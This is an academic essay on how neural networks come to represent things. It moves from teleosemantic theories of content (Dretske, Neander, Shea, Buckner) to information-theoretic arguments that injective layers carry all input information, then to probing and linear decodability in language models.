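In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske turned to how learning gives a state its function. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, traces the account to a distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician who wired the thermostat to the boiler is a structuring cause, since her work explains why a fall in temperature starts the heating and not the lights. For Dretske, learning does the wiring in an animal. With a bird that learns to catch flies, the explanation runs as follows:

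1. Before learning, some state N in the bird's brain already tends to occur when a fly is near, so N indicates flies.
2. The bird sometimes pecks. Pecking brings food if there is a fly and nothing if there isn't.
3. Because N indicates flies, pecks that follow N bring food more often than other pecks do. Learning therefore strengthens the connection from N to pecking.
4. N now has the function of indicating flies, because its indicating them is the reason it came to control the pecking.
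5. Later the wind blows a seed past, N occurs and the bird pecks. N has not done what learning recruited it to do, so it misrepresents the seed as a fly.

On any one occasion, N triggers the peck through its physical properties alone. But N came to trigger it because of what N indicated in the past, so content helps to explain behaviour.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that learning can give N this function only in a creature that already has the right causal and functional organisation, and the account was supposed to explain that organisation. We can at least describe a neural network's organisation without mentioning content, as units, weights, a loss function and a rule for updating the weights. Wu would probably answer that training such a network yields only a statistical encoding, a state tuned to regularities in the data.

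Buckner's own objection is a dilemma about how well N must indicate flies during learning. If the correlation must be perfect, few real learners qualify, a problem the learning period already faced. If a weaker correlation is enough, N also indicates *housefly*, *prey* and *small, dark, moving speck*, because each of these correlates with food to some degree and learning by reward is sensitive only to such correlations. Dretske recognized this danger, writing that without a definite function, we can excuse any error by changing what the state was supposed to indicate.

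### Neander and Shea on the same frog

The philosopher Karen Neander argues in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A system can respond only to what affects it. Size, darkness and movement affect a frog's eye, but nutritional value does not. The state that makes a frog snap therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is accurate even when that thing is an inedible pellet.

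Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from what the whole system has come to do. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that has been stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's own contribution to keeping the system going. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this to frogs, which went on snapping at small black things because those things tended to be flies. A frog that swallows a pellet has therefore failed at its task.

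Content is then the correlation that explains how the system performs its task. Harding says that to be exploitable in Shea's sense, such a correlation must hold across a range of values of the state and the property, and for a single underlying reason, so that it extends to new cases. This excludes the horse unit's correlation with the photographer who happened to take every picture that activated it. Harding argues that a probe that succeeds on held-out data shows that a correlation is exploitable. But if the held-out pictures come from the same collection, a probe for the photographer would succeed too, so the test images must come from a collection without that coincidence.

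### What lowered the loss

In a classifier, gradient descent plays the part of the bird's learning. In the simplest case, the horse unit feeds directly into the output for "horse". For the standard loss function, training on one image changes the connecting weight w by

Δw = η(y − p)a,

where a is the unit's activation (1 for on, 0 for off), y is 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 otherwise, p is the probability the network gives to "horse", and η sets the size of the step.

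Suppose that early in training the unit is on for 60 images of horses and 20 other images, and p is 0.1 for every image. Each horse raises w by 0.9η and each of the others lowers it by 0.1η, for a total change of 54η − 2η = 52η. Images that leave the unit off don't change w, because a is 0. If only 8 of the 80 images showed horses, the same proportion as in the whole training set, the increases and decreases would cancel. So w grows because a horse is more likely when the unit is on than the network predicted, which is Dretske's third step.

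The match with Dretske is imperfect. The bird's state already indicated flies before learning recruited it, whereas gradient descent adjusts the unit's incoming weights, so training shapes what the unit indicates while giving it an influence on the output.

Unlike the appeal to a learning period, this account can allow for errors during training. Suppose the training set is the original 1,000 images, including the night cows, and the later layers receive input only from this unit. The table gives the lowest total loss, in bits, that those layers could reach with each of three versions of the unit.

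| Images that turn the unit on | Lowest total loss (bits) |
|---|---:|
| None | 469 |
| 90 horses and 30 cows at night | 176 |
| 90 horses | 79 |

The unit's responses to horses explain why the loss is so much lower than 469 bits, though its responses to night cows add 97 bits to the loss. Mutual information ranked *horse or cow at night* above *horse*, but training on these labels gives the unit the function of indicating horses, so all 30 responses to cows are errors.

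If the training set contains no images of cows at night, *horse* and *horse or cow at night* pick out the same training images. A defender can then reply, much as Prinz did, that only horses helped lower the loss.

### Horses and horse-shaped outlines

That reply fails, as it did for the large four-legged shape, when a property was present whenever a horse was. If every horse in the training set had a visible horse-shaped outline, and nothing else did, then replacing "horse" with "horse-shaped outline" doesn't change any term in the calculation. *Horse* and *horse-shaped outline* therefore score equally, and the training history alone doesn't determine whether the unit's response to a wooden cut-out of a horse is an error.

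A few extra images would have made one unit perform better than the other. For example, two units that each activate for 90 horses perform equally well on a training set with no night cows. If 20 cut-outs labelled "no horse" are added, and one unit activates for all of them while the other activates for none, the first unit performs worse. When the later layers have no other information, their total loss is about 75 bits higher with that unit.

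One could appeal to the labellers, as Fodor imagined Dretske appealing to the child's teacher, but this works only if they would have noticed a cut-out and written "no horse". If they worked quickly from small photographs, a good cut-out would have fooled them, and their labels would have depended on the horse-shaped outline.

Neander's approach supports taking the content to be the outline, because the outline affects the pixels and whether the animal is a horse makes no further difference to them. On Shea's approach, the better candidate is whatever played the role for the network that food plays for the frog. The nearest equivalent is the label, since the loss depends on the label and not on the animal. The content might then be *image that people label "horse"*, and responding to a donkey that the labellers mistook for a horse would count as a success.

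### Where learning is heading

Buckner's theory, published in the journal *Ergo*, bases content on future learning instead. A representation's content is whatever it would probably come to indicate better if the learner revised it through error-correcting learning in its actual environment. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past discriminations do not show that her concept excluded tigers. But further experience would very probably have narrowed it to cats, so on his theory she was already wrong about the tiger.

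On Buckner's account, the learner must be able to detect its own errors. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and learns from not finding them. Buckner excludes supervised learning, in which an outside source supplies the right answers, because that source would then provide what the theory should explain. A classifier trained on labels therefore gets no content in this way, but a network that predicts video might. If the network took a wooden cut-out for a horse and wrongly predicted that it would walk, further training could make the unit involved respond less to cut-outs and more to horses.

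The theory also suggests how to test disputed contents. For years, researchers disagreed over whether ravens and chimpanzees represent what others see or only which way others' eyes point. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to find food by watching through a peephole as an experimenter hid it. Later the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded the food as if a rival were watching, although they could see no other raven's eyes. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represent what others see, though not all the sceptics agree.

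Buckner's theory can also fail to settle whether the horse unit represents horses or their outlines. If no cut-out ever appears, no prediction error will distinguish the two. He cites William James's remark that if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, we would hardly tell coldness from wetness. Networks with frozen weights pose another difficulty. Buckner denies this kind of content to frogs that keep snapping at pellets however often they get no food, and a network that nobody will ever retrain seems to be in the same position.

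### Functions about text

A language model raises the problem about labels on a larger scale. In pretraining, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. Gradient descent then raises the probability of the token that came next. The model's internal states lower the loss by correlating with tokens, so the functions they acquire in training may concern only text. Yet according to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), teleosemantics holds that for a state to be about the world, it must have a function that involves the world and was acquired through the system's history.

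*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* has an example in which whether a model's answer is correct depends on which of the two kinds of function the model has. In the example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard, and a model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

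In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's vectors could refer to things in the world without a human interpreter. To answer the worry about text, they distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by doing so. The clearest source of ultimate functions is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its scores guide further training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, because truth depends on the world, a model trained this way acquires the function of producing true statements and misrepresents when it produces false ones.

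They think a model can be connected to the world even if it learns only from text. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned of it from others, and training text connects a model to uranium in a similar way. They also don't think training on images is enough to make that connection. In their view, CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, doesn't refer to anything in the world, because its training gives it no function that involves the world.

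More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, appears to track the state of the board. Tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move, so training may have given the model a function that concerns the game as well as the notation.

Human feedback has its own version of the outline problem. Raters reward what they believe, so if they haven't heard about Kraków they will reward "Warsaw". When their beliefs are true, the reward doesn't distinguish *true* from *what the raters think is true*. That changes only when something other than opinion decides the reward, such as whether a program the model has written passes or fails when run. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters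 but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

A model whose function concerns only text could still have internal states about the world. For example, a pretrained model asked to write like someone bad at geography might start from the true capitals and then change them. To find out whether a model relies on the facts or on word statistics, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes strengthening the model's correspondence to each separately and comparing the effects on prediction. This test needs cases where the two differ, such as Australia, whose name probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

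### Two stages of training

Pretraining and later tuning use different objectives, and the same state may help with both. Suppose developers tune the horse classifier to warn drivers about large animals on the road, changing only the later layers. The horse unit responds as before. But the system should now warn about a cow at night, so the 30 responses that raised the loss in the first stage lower it in the second. Those responses are errors if the first stage fixes the unit's content, but they are correct if the second does, because the unit then represents something like *large animal*.

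*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* counts an outcome as a success if it helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it. On that view, tuning can add a function without removing the old one, so the unit may be wrong as a horse detector while being right as part of a warning system. Harding avoids the choice by stipulating the task. She also notes that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt, which changes no weights, can stabilise anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such learning can give a model functions that involve the world, though these functions last only as long as the prompt.

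### Unfamiliar inputs

Harding writes that a state may go wrong because something fails in the part of the system that produces it, or because the inputs have changed and the environment has become uncooperative. Some teleosemantic theorists, including Neander in earlier work, usually deny that the second kind of case is misrepresentation. This matters a great deal for a network that was never trained on cows at night, because every upstream layer does exactly what training shaped it to do when the network processes one. Apart from hardware faults, nothing in a deterministic network breaks down, so if error required a breakdown, a trained network would almost never misrepresent anything.

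A defender of Neander's approach could say that error requires only that the unit fail to perform its function. If its function is to respond to horse-shaped outlines, it fails when it activates for a cow in the dark whose outline isn't horse-shaped. If the cow's outline is horse-shaped, the unit has performed its function, and the error lies in the network's output, "horse". Those who prefer the content *horse* can point to a smoke alarm set off by steam. The alarm works as built but still gives a false alarm, because its purpose is to warn of smoke.

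### The same weights without a history

If function comes from history, two identical networks can differ in content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The equivalent for a network is a random number generator that happens to produce the weights of the trained horse classifier. The two networks give the same activations for every image, but on Dretske's theory the trained one is wrong about the night cows, while the random one represents nothing and so cannot be wrong. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file differs from the random network because training the original explains the copy's weights.

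Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts this result for a newly formed duplicate, but holds that the duplicate can acquire content as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. A random network with frozen weights would not learn. But people might keep using it because it labels horses well, and this could count as stabilising what it does.

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, replaces the historical notion of function with one from the philosopher Robert Cummins, on which a part's function is what it currently contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The function narrows the possible contents of a state, and the state's content is whichever of these it shares the most mutual information with. On this view, the random network's states have the same contents as the trained network's because the two networks have the same capacities. But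 a classifier that can pick out horses can also pick out horse-shaped outlines, so someone has to specify which capacity needs explaining. Buckner's theory doesn't depend on history either, provided that both networks would go on to learn in the same way from the same surroundings.

The coincidence is too unlikely to matter in practice. Even with only 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the chance of producing one particular set at random is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰. However, researchers often study networks whose developers have published the weights but kept the training data private. They can find out what activates a unit in such a network, but if Dretske or Shea is right, whether the unit misrepresents a cow at night may depend on images the researchers have never seen.

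## Why every layer carries information about everything in the input

Theories of function select a state's content from the many things the state carries information about. Anyone who thinks that carrying information is already enough for representing makes no such selection. When the state is a whole layer of a network, there is then almost nothing about the input that it fails to represent. The argument runs as follows:

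1. A state represents a property if it carries Shannon information about it, and the more it carries, the more fully it represents the property.
2. A layer's activations depend only on the input and the fixed weights.
3. The mapping from inputs to activations is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same activations.
4. The layer therefore carries exactly as much information about any property as the input does.
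5. So every layer represents every property that the input bears on, to the same degree as every other layer, before training as well as after.

Step 4 follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. For any function f,

I(Z; f(S)) ≤ I(Z; S),

where S is the input and Z is any property. Anyone who has the input can calculate f(S) for themselves, so f(S) cannot tell them anything about Z that S did not. Let h(S) be the layer's activations. If h is injective, some function g recovers each input from its activations, so that g(h(S)) = S. Applying the inequality to h and then to g gives

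I(Z; S) ≥ I(Z; h(S)) ≥ I(Z; g(h(S))) = I(Z; S).

The first and last quantities are equal, so the one between them must equal both. This holds as long as g exists, even if no one could find it in practice.

Suppose a language model receives one of a million distinct sentences, all equally likely. The sentence has an entropy of log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. An injective layer produces different activations for each sentence, so it also carries 19.9 bits about which sentence the model received. This is true of every injective layer, early or late, with trained or random weights. If half the sentences are in the past tense, each of these layers carries exactly 1 bit about whether the sentence is in the past tense. If half have an even number of letters, each layer also carries exactly 1 bit about that. Training cannot raise any of these figures, because the untrained injective layers already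 carry all the information in the input.

Dretske's requirement of certainty doesn't narrow down what a layer carries information about. The horse unit failed that requirement, but if a whole layer has different activations for each of the 1,000 images, its exact activations make it certain what the image shows, who took it and how many fence posts are in the background. Even when the network labels a cow at night "horse", the layer's activations carry the information that it is a cow. Dretske could reply that a state's content is only the most specific information it carries. But for an injective layer, that information is which exact image the network received, so all injective layers would have the same content.

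### A theorem about BERT

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues introduced this argument to research on probes in 2020 with *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They showed that if a probe estimates mutual information, we already know the true answer for BERT.

BERT produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and the vector also depends on the other words. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for words in two different sentences, or at two positions in one sentence. They consider this a mild assumption, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. If someone drew each vector at random from a normal distribution, the probability of drawing the same one twice would be zero. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because BERT calculates its vectors rather than drawing them at random.

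If the assumption holds, BERT's vectors for a sentence carry exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice, as above. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, by their own definition of probing, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical".

They also argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. A probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, and this cannot be lower than the uncertainty that really remains once the vector R is known. So

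I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy of the probe,

and the gap between the two sides is the probe's own error. For parts of speech in English, H(Z) was 3.61 bits and the best probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, so BERT's vectors carry at least about 3.38 bits. A simpler probe with a cross-entropy of 1 bit would have established only 2.61 bits for the same vectors. Many researchers preferred simple probes, because they worried that a complex one might learn the task itself instead of showing what the vectors encode. In terms of mutual information there is no difference, since a probe can predict the label only from information that the vectors carry.

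As a baseline, Pimentel and colleagues use control functions, which remove some information from the vectors before a probe receives them. One of theirs replaces BERT's vector for a word with a vector from fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They define the gain as

G = I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R)),

where c is the control function. By the data-processing inequality, the gain cannot be negative. With perfect probes, it would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself. That is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

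They estimated the gain in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. The largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean, or about 9 per cent of the initial uncertainty. In the other six languages the estimate was zero or slightly negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. For dependency labels, which give the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but the gain was never more than about 12 per cent.

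The true gain cannot be negative, so the negative figures must be estimation errors. With limited training data, the probes learned more from fastText's vectors than from BERT's, although BERT's carry at least as much information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much there is. They did not define ease of extraction, but researchers working on usable information try to do so.

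### Why different prompts give different activations

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT and Llama models. These models predict the next token from the vector at the last position of the prompt, and with probability 1, no two prompts produce the same last vector. The activations at any earlier layer determine that vector, so no two prompts can share all their activations at an earlier layer either.

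The proof requires a finite vocabulary, a limit on the length of prompts, and initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The activation functions must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that many common ones have. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The idea of the proof is this:

1. Take two different prompts. The squared distance between their last vectors depends on the weights, and the prompts collide if it is zero.
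2. This distance is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts. For example, an attention head can copy information to the last position from the first place where the prompts differ.
4. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making these two prompts collide. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.
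5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. The probability therefore stays at zero throughout training.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend this proof to a model's next-token probabilities. If the extension holds, the first premise of the triviality argument implies that these probabilities also represent everything in the prompt.

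Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, and compared the last vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. For two small models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model. They also present an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's activations.

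Collisions are still possible in a model deliberately designed to have them. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same initial vector, the model cannot distinguish prompts that differ only in which of the two they contain. The proof also doesn't cover models that round their activations or use activation functions with sharp corners.

A transformer can give different prompts different activations even though most of its components are not injective, meaning that they can send two different numbers to the same number. This is possible because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite list, and the particular vectors that prompts produce can avoid all of these collisions. The blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, which has the same title as the paper, says that readers may find the title misleading or deliberately provocative because most of the components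 are not injective.

Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to each layer separately but raises a more serious limitation, describing the guarantee about training as an idealisation. Real training does not strictly meet the proof's conditions, because computers store weights with limited precision and training often uses techniques such as clipping large gradients.

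Injectivity is compatible with the results in Badger's *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), which appear to show that language models retain little of their input. Badger trained a second network to reconstruct passages of 512 tokens from a transformer's last vector alone. It recovered about 5 per cent of the tokens, compared with 4.7 per cent from a transformer with random weights and about a third from one trained to reproduce its input. Badger accepts that practically every model produces a different vector for each input in a finite collection, but he asks whether anyone could find the inverse with a realistic amount of computing. His trained and untrained models can carry equal amounts of Shannon information even if a decoder recovers almost none of it.

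The theorem does not cover the horse classifier, because Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models for future work. A classifier may also discard information, for example if many of its units output zero whenever their total is negative. But the triviality argument requires only that no two of the 1,000 images produce the same activations, which is very likely in a layer with thousands of units.

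### Infinite information and the width of the bins

A finite set of prompts contains a finite amount of information, but when the input varies continuously, the mutual information between it and a layer is usually infinite. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a unit simply copies it. If we divide the activation's range into 8 equal bins, knowing the bin gives 3 bits of information about the input. With 1,024 bins it gives 10 bits, and with about a million it gives 20. The information grows without limit because finer bins always add more digits of the input.

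Researchers often report an information estimate that depends partly on the bin width they chose. Suppose each bin is 1/1,024 wide and a second unit outputs a quarter of the input. Its activations fill only 256 bins, so the estimate is 8 bits instead of 10, even though no information is lost, since multiplying the activation by 4 gives back the exact input.

This difficulty was central to a dispute that began when Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby published *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They described a fitting phase of training, in which layers gain information about the labels, and a compression phase, in which layers lose information about the input that isn't needed to predict the labels. They thought compression helped explain why networks do well on new examples. Their theory uses the information bottleneck, a method for summarising data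 that keeps what is relevant to one variable and as little else as possible. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) summarises the bold part of their claim, that ordinary training strikes this balance even when the loss function does not include it.

An injective layer loses no information about the input, so it cannot compress in this sense. Andrew Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found that the compression phase depended on the activation function. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the true mutual information is infinite and that binning acts like added noise. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) notes that once training has fixed the weights, the mutual information does not depend on their values.

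Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, call the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations "provably vacuous" for deterministic networks. They explain that the earlier experiments had measured clustering. Training tends to move the activations for images of the same class closer together, so more of them fall into the same bin and the binned estimate drops. This drop is not evidence of lost information. Shwartz-Ziv's later dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), treats the clustering result as support for a compression phase, but reports that the measurements depend strongly on bin size.

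Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided the problem by studying networks whose activations can take only a limited number of values. Such a network can really lose information, and they could calculate the amount exactly. They found that the original results were not artefacts of binning, but that some networks have no compression phase.

### Chance similarity is a different problem

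Large models can also show strong statistical relationships by chance. Landau and Keren use this to support their argument from the disjunction problem, citing Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) for a proof that spurious correlations between activations and target properties multiply as models grow. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper they cite, is about the similarity between two models' activations.

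Gröger and colleagues show that model size alone can raise the similarity scores that researchers had used as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange a set of inputs. With n inputs and d units per layer, its chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n, so two wide layers of unrelated random numbers score higher than two narrow ones. Depth has a similar effect because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare.

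To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one model's activations so that they no longer match the other model's inputs, and recalculate the final score each time. They then count only similarity above about the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with accompanying texts. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score based only on the overlap between two models' ten nearest neighbours for each input. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain the difference between the scores by noting that overlap among neighbours is a much weaker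 kind of agreement than the one originally hypothesised.

Chance similarity of this kind shrinks as researchers add inputs, but the equality in the triviality argument holds however many they add, and shuffling cannot correct for it. Suppose a researcher randomly reassigns the labels "past tense" and "not past tense" among the million sentences. The shuffled labels are another property of the sentences, and an injective layer carries the full 1 bit about that property too. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one would therefore leave zero for tense and for every other property.

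### Rounding and noise

Activations are stored with limited precision, so theorems about real numbers do not strictly apply to them. Von Strauss tested how much this matters by running texts from a collection of 100,000 through Llama 3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding each activation to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in the deeper layers. He also proved that a change cannot cause a collision if it moves every vector by less than half the distance between the closest two.

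Precision limits how much one vector can hold. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 needs at most about 17,000 bits, so it fits. But there are far more possible prompts of 100,000 tokens than possible vectors, so some of those prompts must produce the same vector at the last token. A whole layer avoids this limit because it has a separate vector for every token.

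A few collisions would hardly weaken the argument. They can reduce a layer's information about a property by at most the uncertainty they leave about the input. If two of the million sentences produce the same activations, that uncertainty is 1 bit in two cases out of a million, or 0.000002 bits on average. The layer would still carry at least 0.999998 of the 1 bit about tense.

Noise makes a larger difference. Suppose a researcher adds a random number, typically about 1 in size, to every activation. Two sentences whose activations differ by 0.001 then become almost impossible to tell apart, while two that differ by 50 remain easy to distinguish. The mutual information is now finite and depends on the weights, which is why Goldfeld and colleagues study noisy networks. Training can increase a layer's information about tense by moving the activations for past-tense sentences away from those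 for other sentences.

However, ordinary networks run without this noise, so the researcher has to decide how much to add. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that unit by 10 leaves the network's outputs the same, but a fixed amount of noise then hides less of the unit's information. The researcher could choose the amount by measuring how large a difference in activations has to be before later layers respond to it. The measure would then depend on how the network uses the activations as well as on the information they carry.

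### Single units

The argument can also apply to a single unit, such as the horse unit. Its activation is a number such as 2.371, and a 32-bit number can take about 4 billion values, more than enough to distinguish a million sentences. Unless many inputs give the unit exactly the same activation, its precise value could identify the input as well as the whole layer does. The unit has only two states because the researcher sorted its activations into two groups. Those states have an entropy of only 0.53 bits, too little to identify one image among 1,000, but the researcher needs a reason to think that the later layers also respond only to whether the unit is on.

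Even with two states, the unit carries a little information about many properties of a picture. In the example where 450 of the 1,000 pictures are dark, it carries roughly 0.02 bits about whether a picture is dark. It carries no information about a property only if that property is exactly as common among the pictures that turn the unit on as among the rest, which is rare.

Studying single units at least lets us compare how much information a unit carries about different things. The horse unit carries 0.29 bits about horses and far less about darkness. But to claim that it represents horses and not darkness, we must say how much information is enough for representation.

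### Accepting the conclusion

One can also accept that every layer represents everything in the input, which fits the Level 1 definition that Baker and colleagues describe. For some purposes, information is all that matters. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores a model's activations is in effect storing its users' text, and should protect it accordingly. Their argument depends on whether the activations determine the text, regardless of how the model uses them. They also point out that if a probe fails to find a property, we cannot conclude that the information is missing.

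If we accept the conclusion, saying "this layer represents tense" no longer distinguishes the layer from anything else that preserves the input. It would be equally true of the previous layer, the same layer before training, and the original text. When researchers report that a model comes to represent tense in its middle layers, or only late in training, they mean to describe a change, but in an injective network the mutual information does not change. A defender of the liberal view can say that the information has become easier to extract or that the network has begun to use it, but neither is a change in how much information the layer carries.

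## Whether linear decodability is enough

Two layers can carry the same information but differ in how easily a simple decoder, usually a linear probe, can extract it. One could therefore propose that a layer represents a property if and only if a linear probe can decode the property from it. This would explain how training can change what a layer represents even when the layer's mutual information with the input stays the same.

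### Explicit information

The main argument for the proposal is that a linear probe resembles a unit in the next layer. A typical unit multiplies each activation it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Up to that last step, the unit does what a linear probe does. So if a property is linearly decodable from a layer, a single unit in the next layer could respond to it. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists call information "explicit" when one plausible further stage of processing can access it.

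Suppose units A and B are each on or off, and the property of interest is whether exactly one of them is on. Together the two units carry complete information about this property, but no linear probe can detect it. A linear probe adds up a weight for each unit that is on and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. When neither unit is on, the total is 0 and must not exceed the threshold, so the threshold can't be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold on its own, so their sum does too, and the probe gives the wrong answer when both units are on. Now suppose the next layer keeps A and B and adds a unit C that is on only when both are. Then A + B − 2C is 1 when exactly one of A and B is on, and 0 otherwise. C adds no Shannon information, because A and B determine it, but it makes the property linearly decodable.

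The standard biological example is the retina, whose information about objects is not linearly decodable. Someone could object that a complicated decoder could still recover which object a person is looking at, and Baker and colleagues point out that the person's own brain contains such a decoder. The retina might then represent objects for that person, much as an encrypted file represents its original text for anyone with the key. Requiring a linear decoder rules out this argument by limiting in advance what the decoder may do.

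Limiting representation to what is linearly decodable also allows for error. Baker and colleagues imagine brain activity that differs between faces and face-like objects, such as electrical sockets, but that no linear boundary can fully separate. The best linear decoder will then classify some sockets as faces, and we could count those as misrepresentations. The disjunction problem remains, though. If the activation along one direction in a layer is 1 for horses and 0 for everything else, and the activation along another is 1 for cows at night and 0 for everything else, their sum is a linear decoder for *horse or cow at night*. With ten such directions for ten kinds of animal, a linear probe can decode every possible grouping of them.

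### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers expect linear probes to work because of the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022 as the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of those papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it.

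There is some reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that networks rely heavily on weighted sums, which can manipulate a direction with little distortion, so training may favour directions. Probes have also found directions for sentiment, gender, refusal and many other properties. But the same paper calls the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a clean and universal direction, "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

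Lee and colleagues list several exceptions to the hypothesis. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some arrange numbers in a spiral when they add. One recurrent network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. An exception can still be linearly decodable. If the seven days lie around a circle, a straight line in the plane of the circle can separate any one day from the other six, but it cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the rest.

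The weak version is only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute this, since a defender can always reply that the claim didn't cover that feature. They propose testing one claim at a time, with a fixed model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and a stated tolerance for error. They also separate the claim that a feature has become linearly decodable from the claim that the network uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

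Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which feature it is trained to decode. Linear probes trained on Othello-GPT to tell black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's were 99 per cent accurate. A piece's colour follows from who owns it and whose turn it is, but the relation has the same form as the property of units A and B. The piece is black if exactly one of two things is true: it belongs to the player about to move, or it is White's turn. A linear probe could therefore fail to decode colour even if both of those facts were perfectly decodable.

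### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Linear probes are less limited than they sound, because a layer may have thousands of dimensions. In 1965 the American information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling N points "yes" or "no" a linear classifier can reproduce in d dimensions:

C(N,d) = 2 Σ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to d−1.

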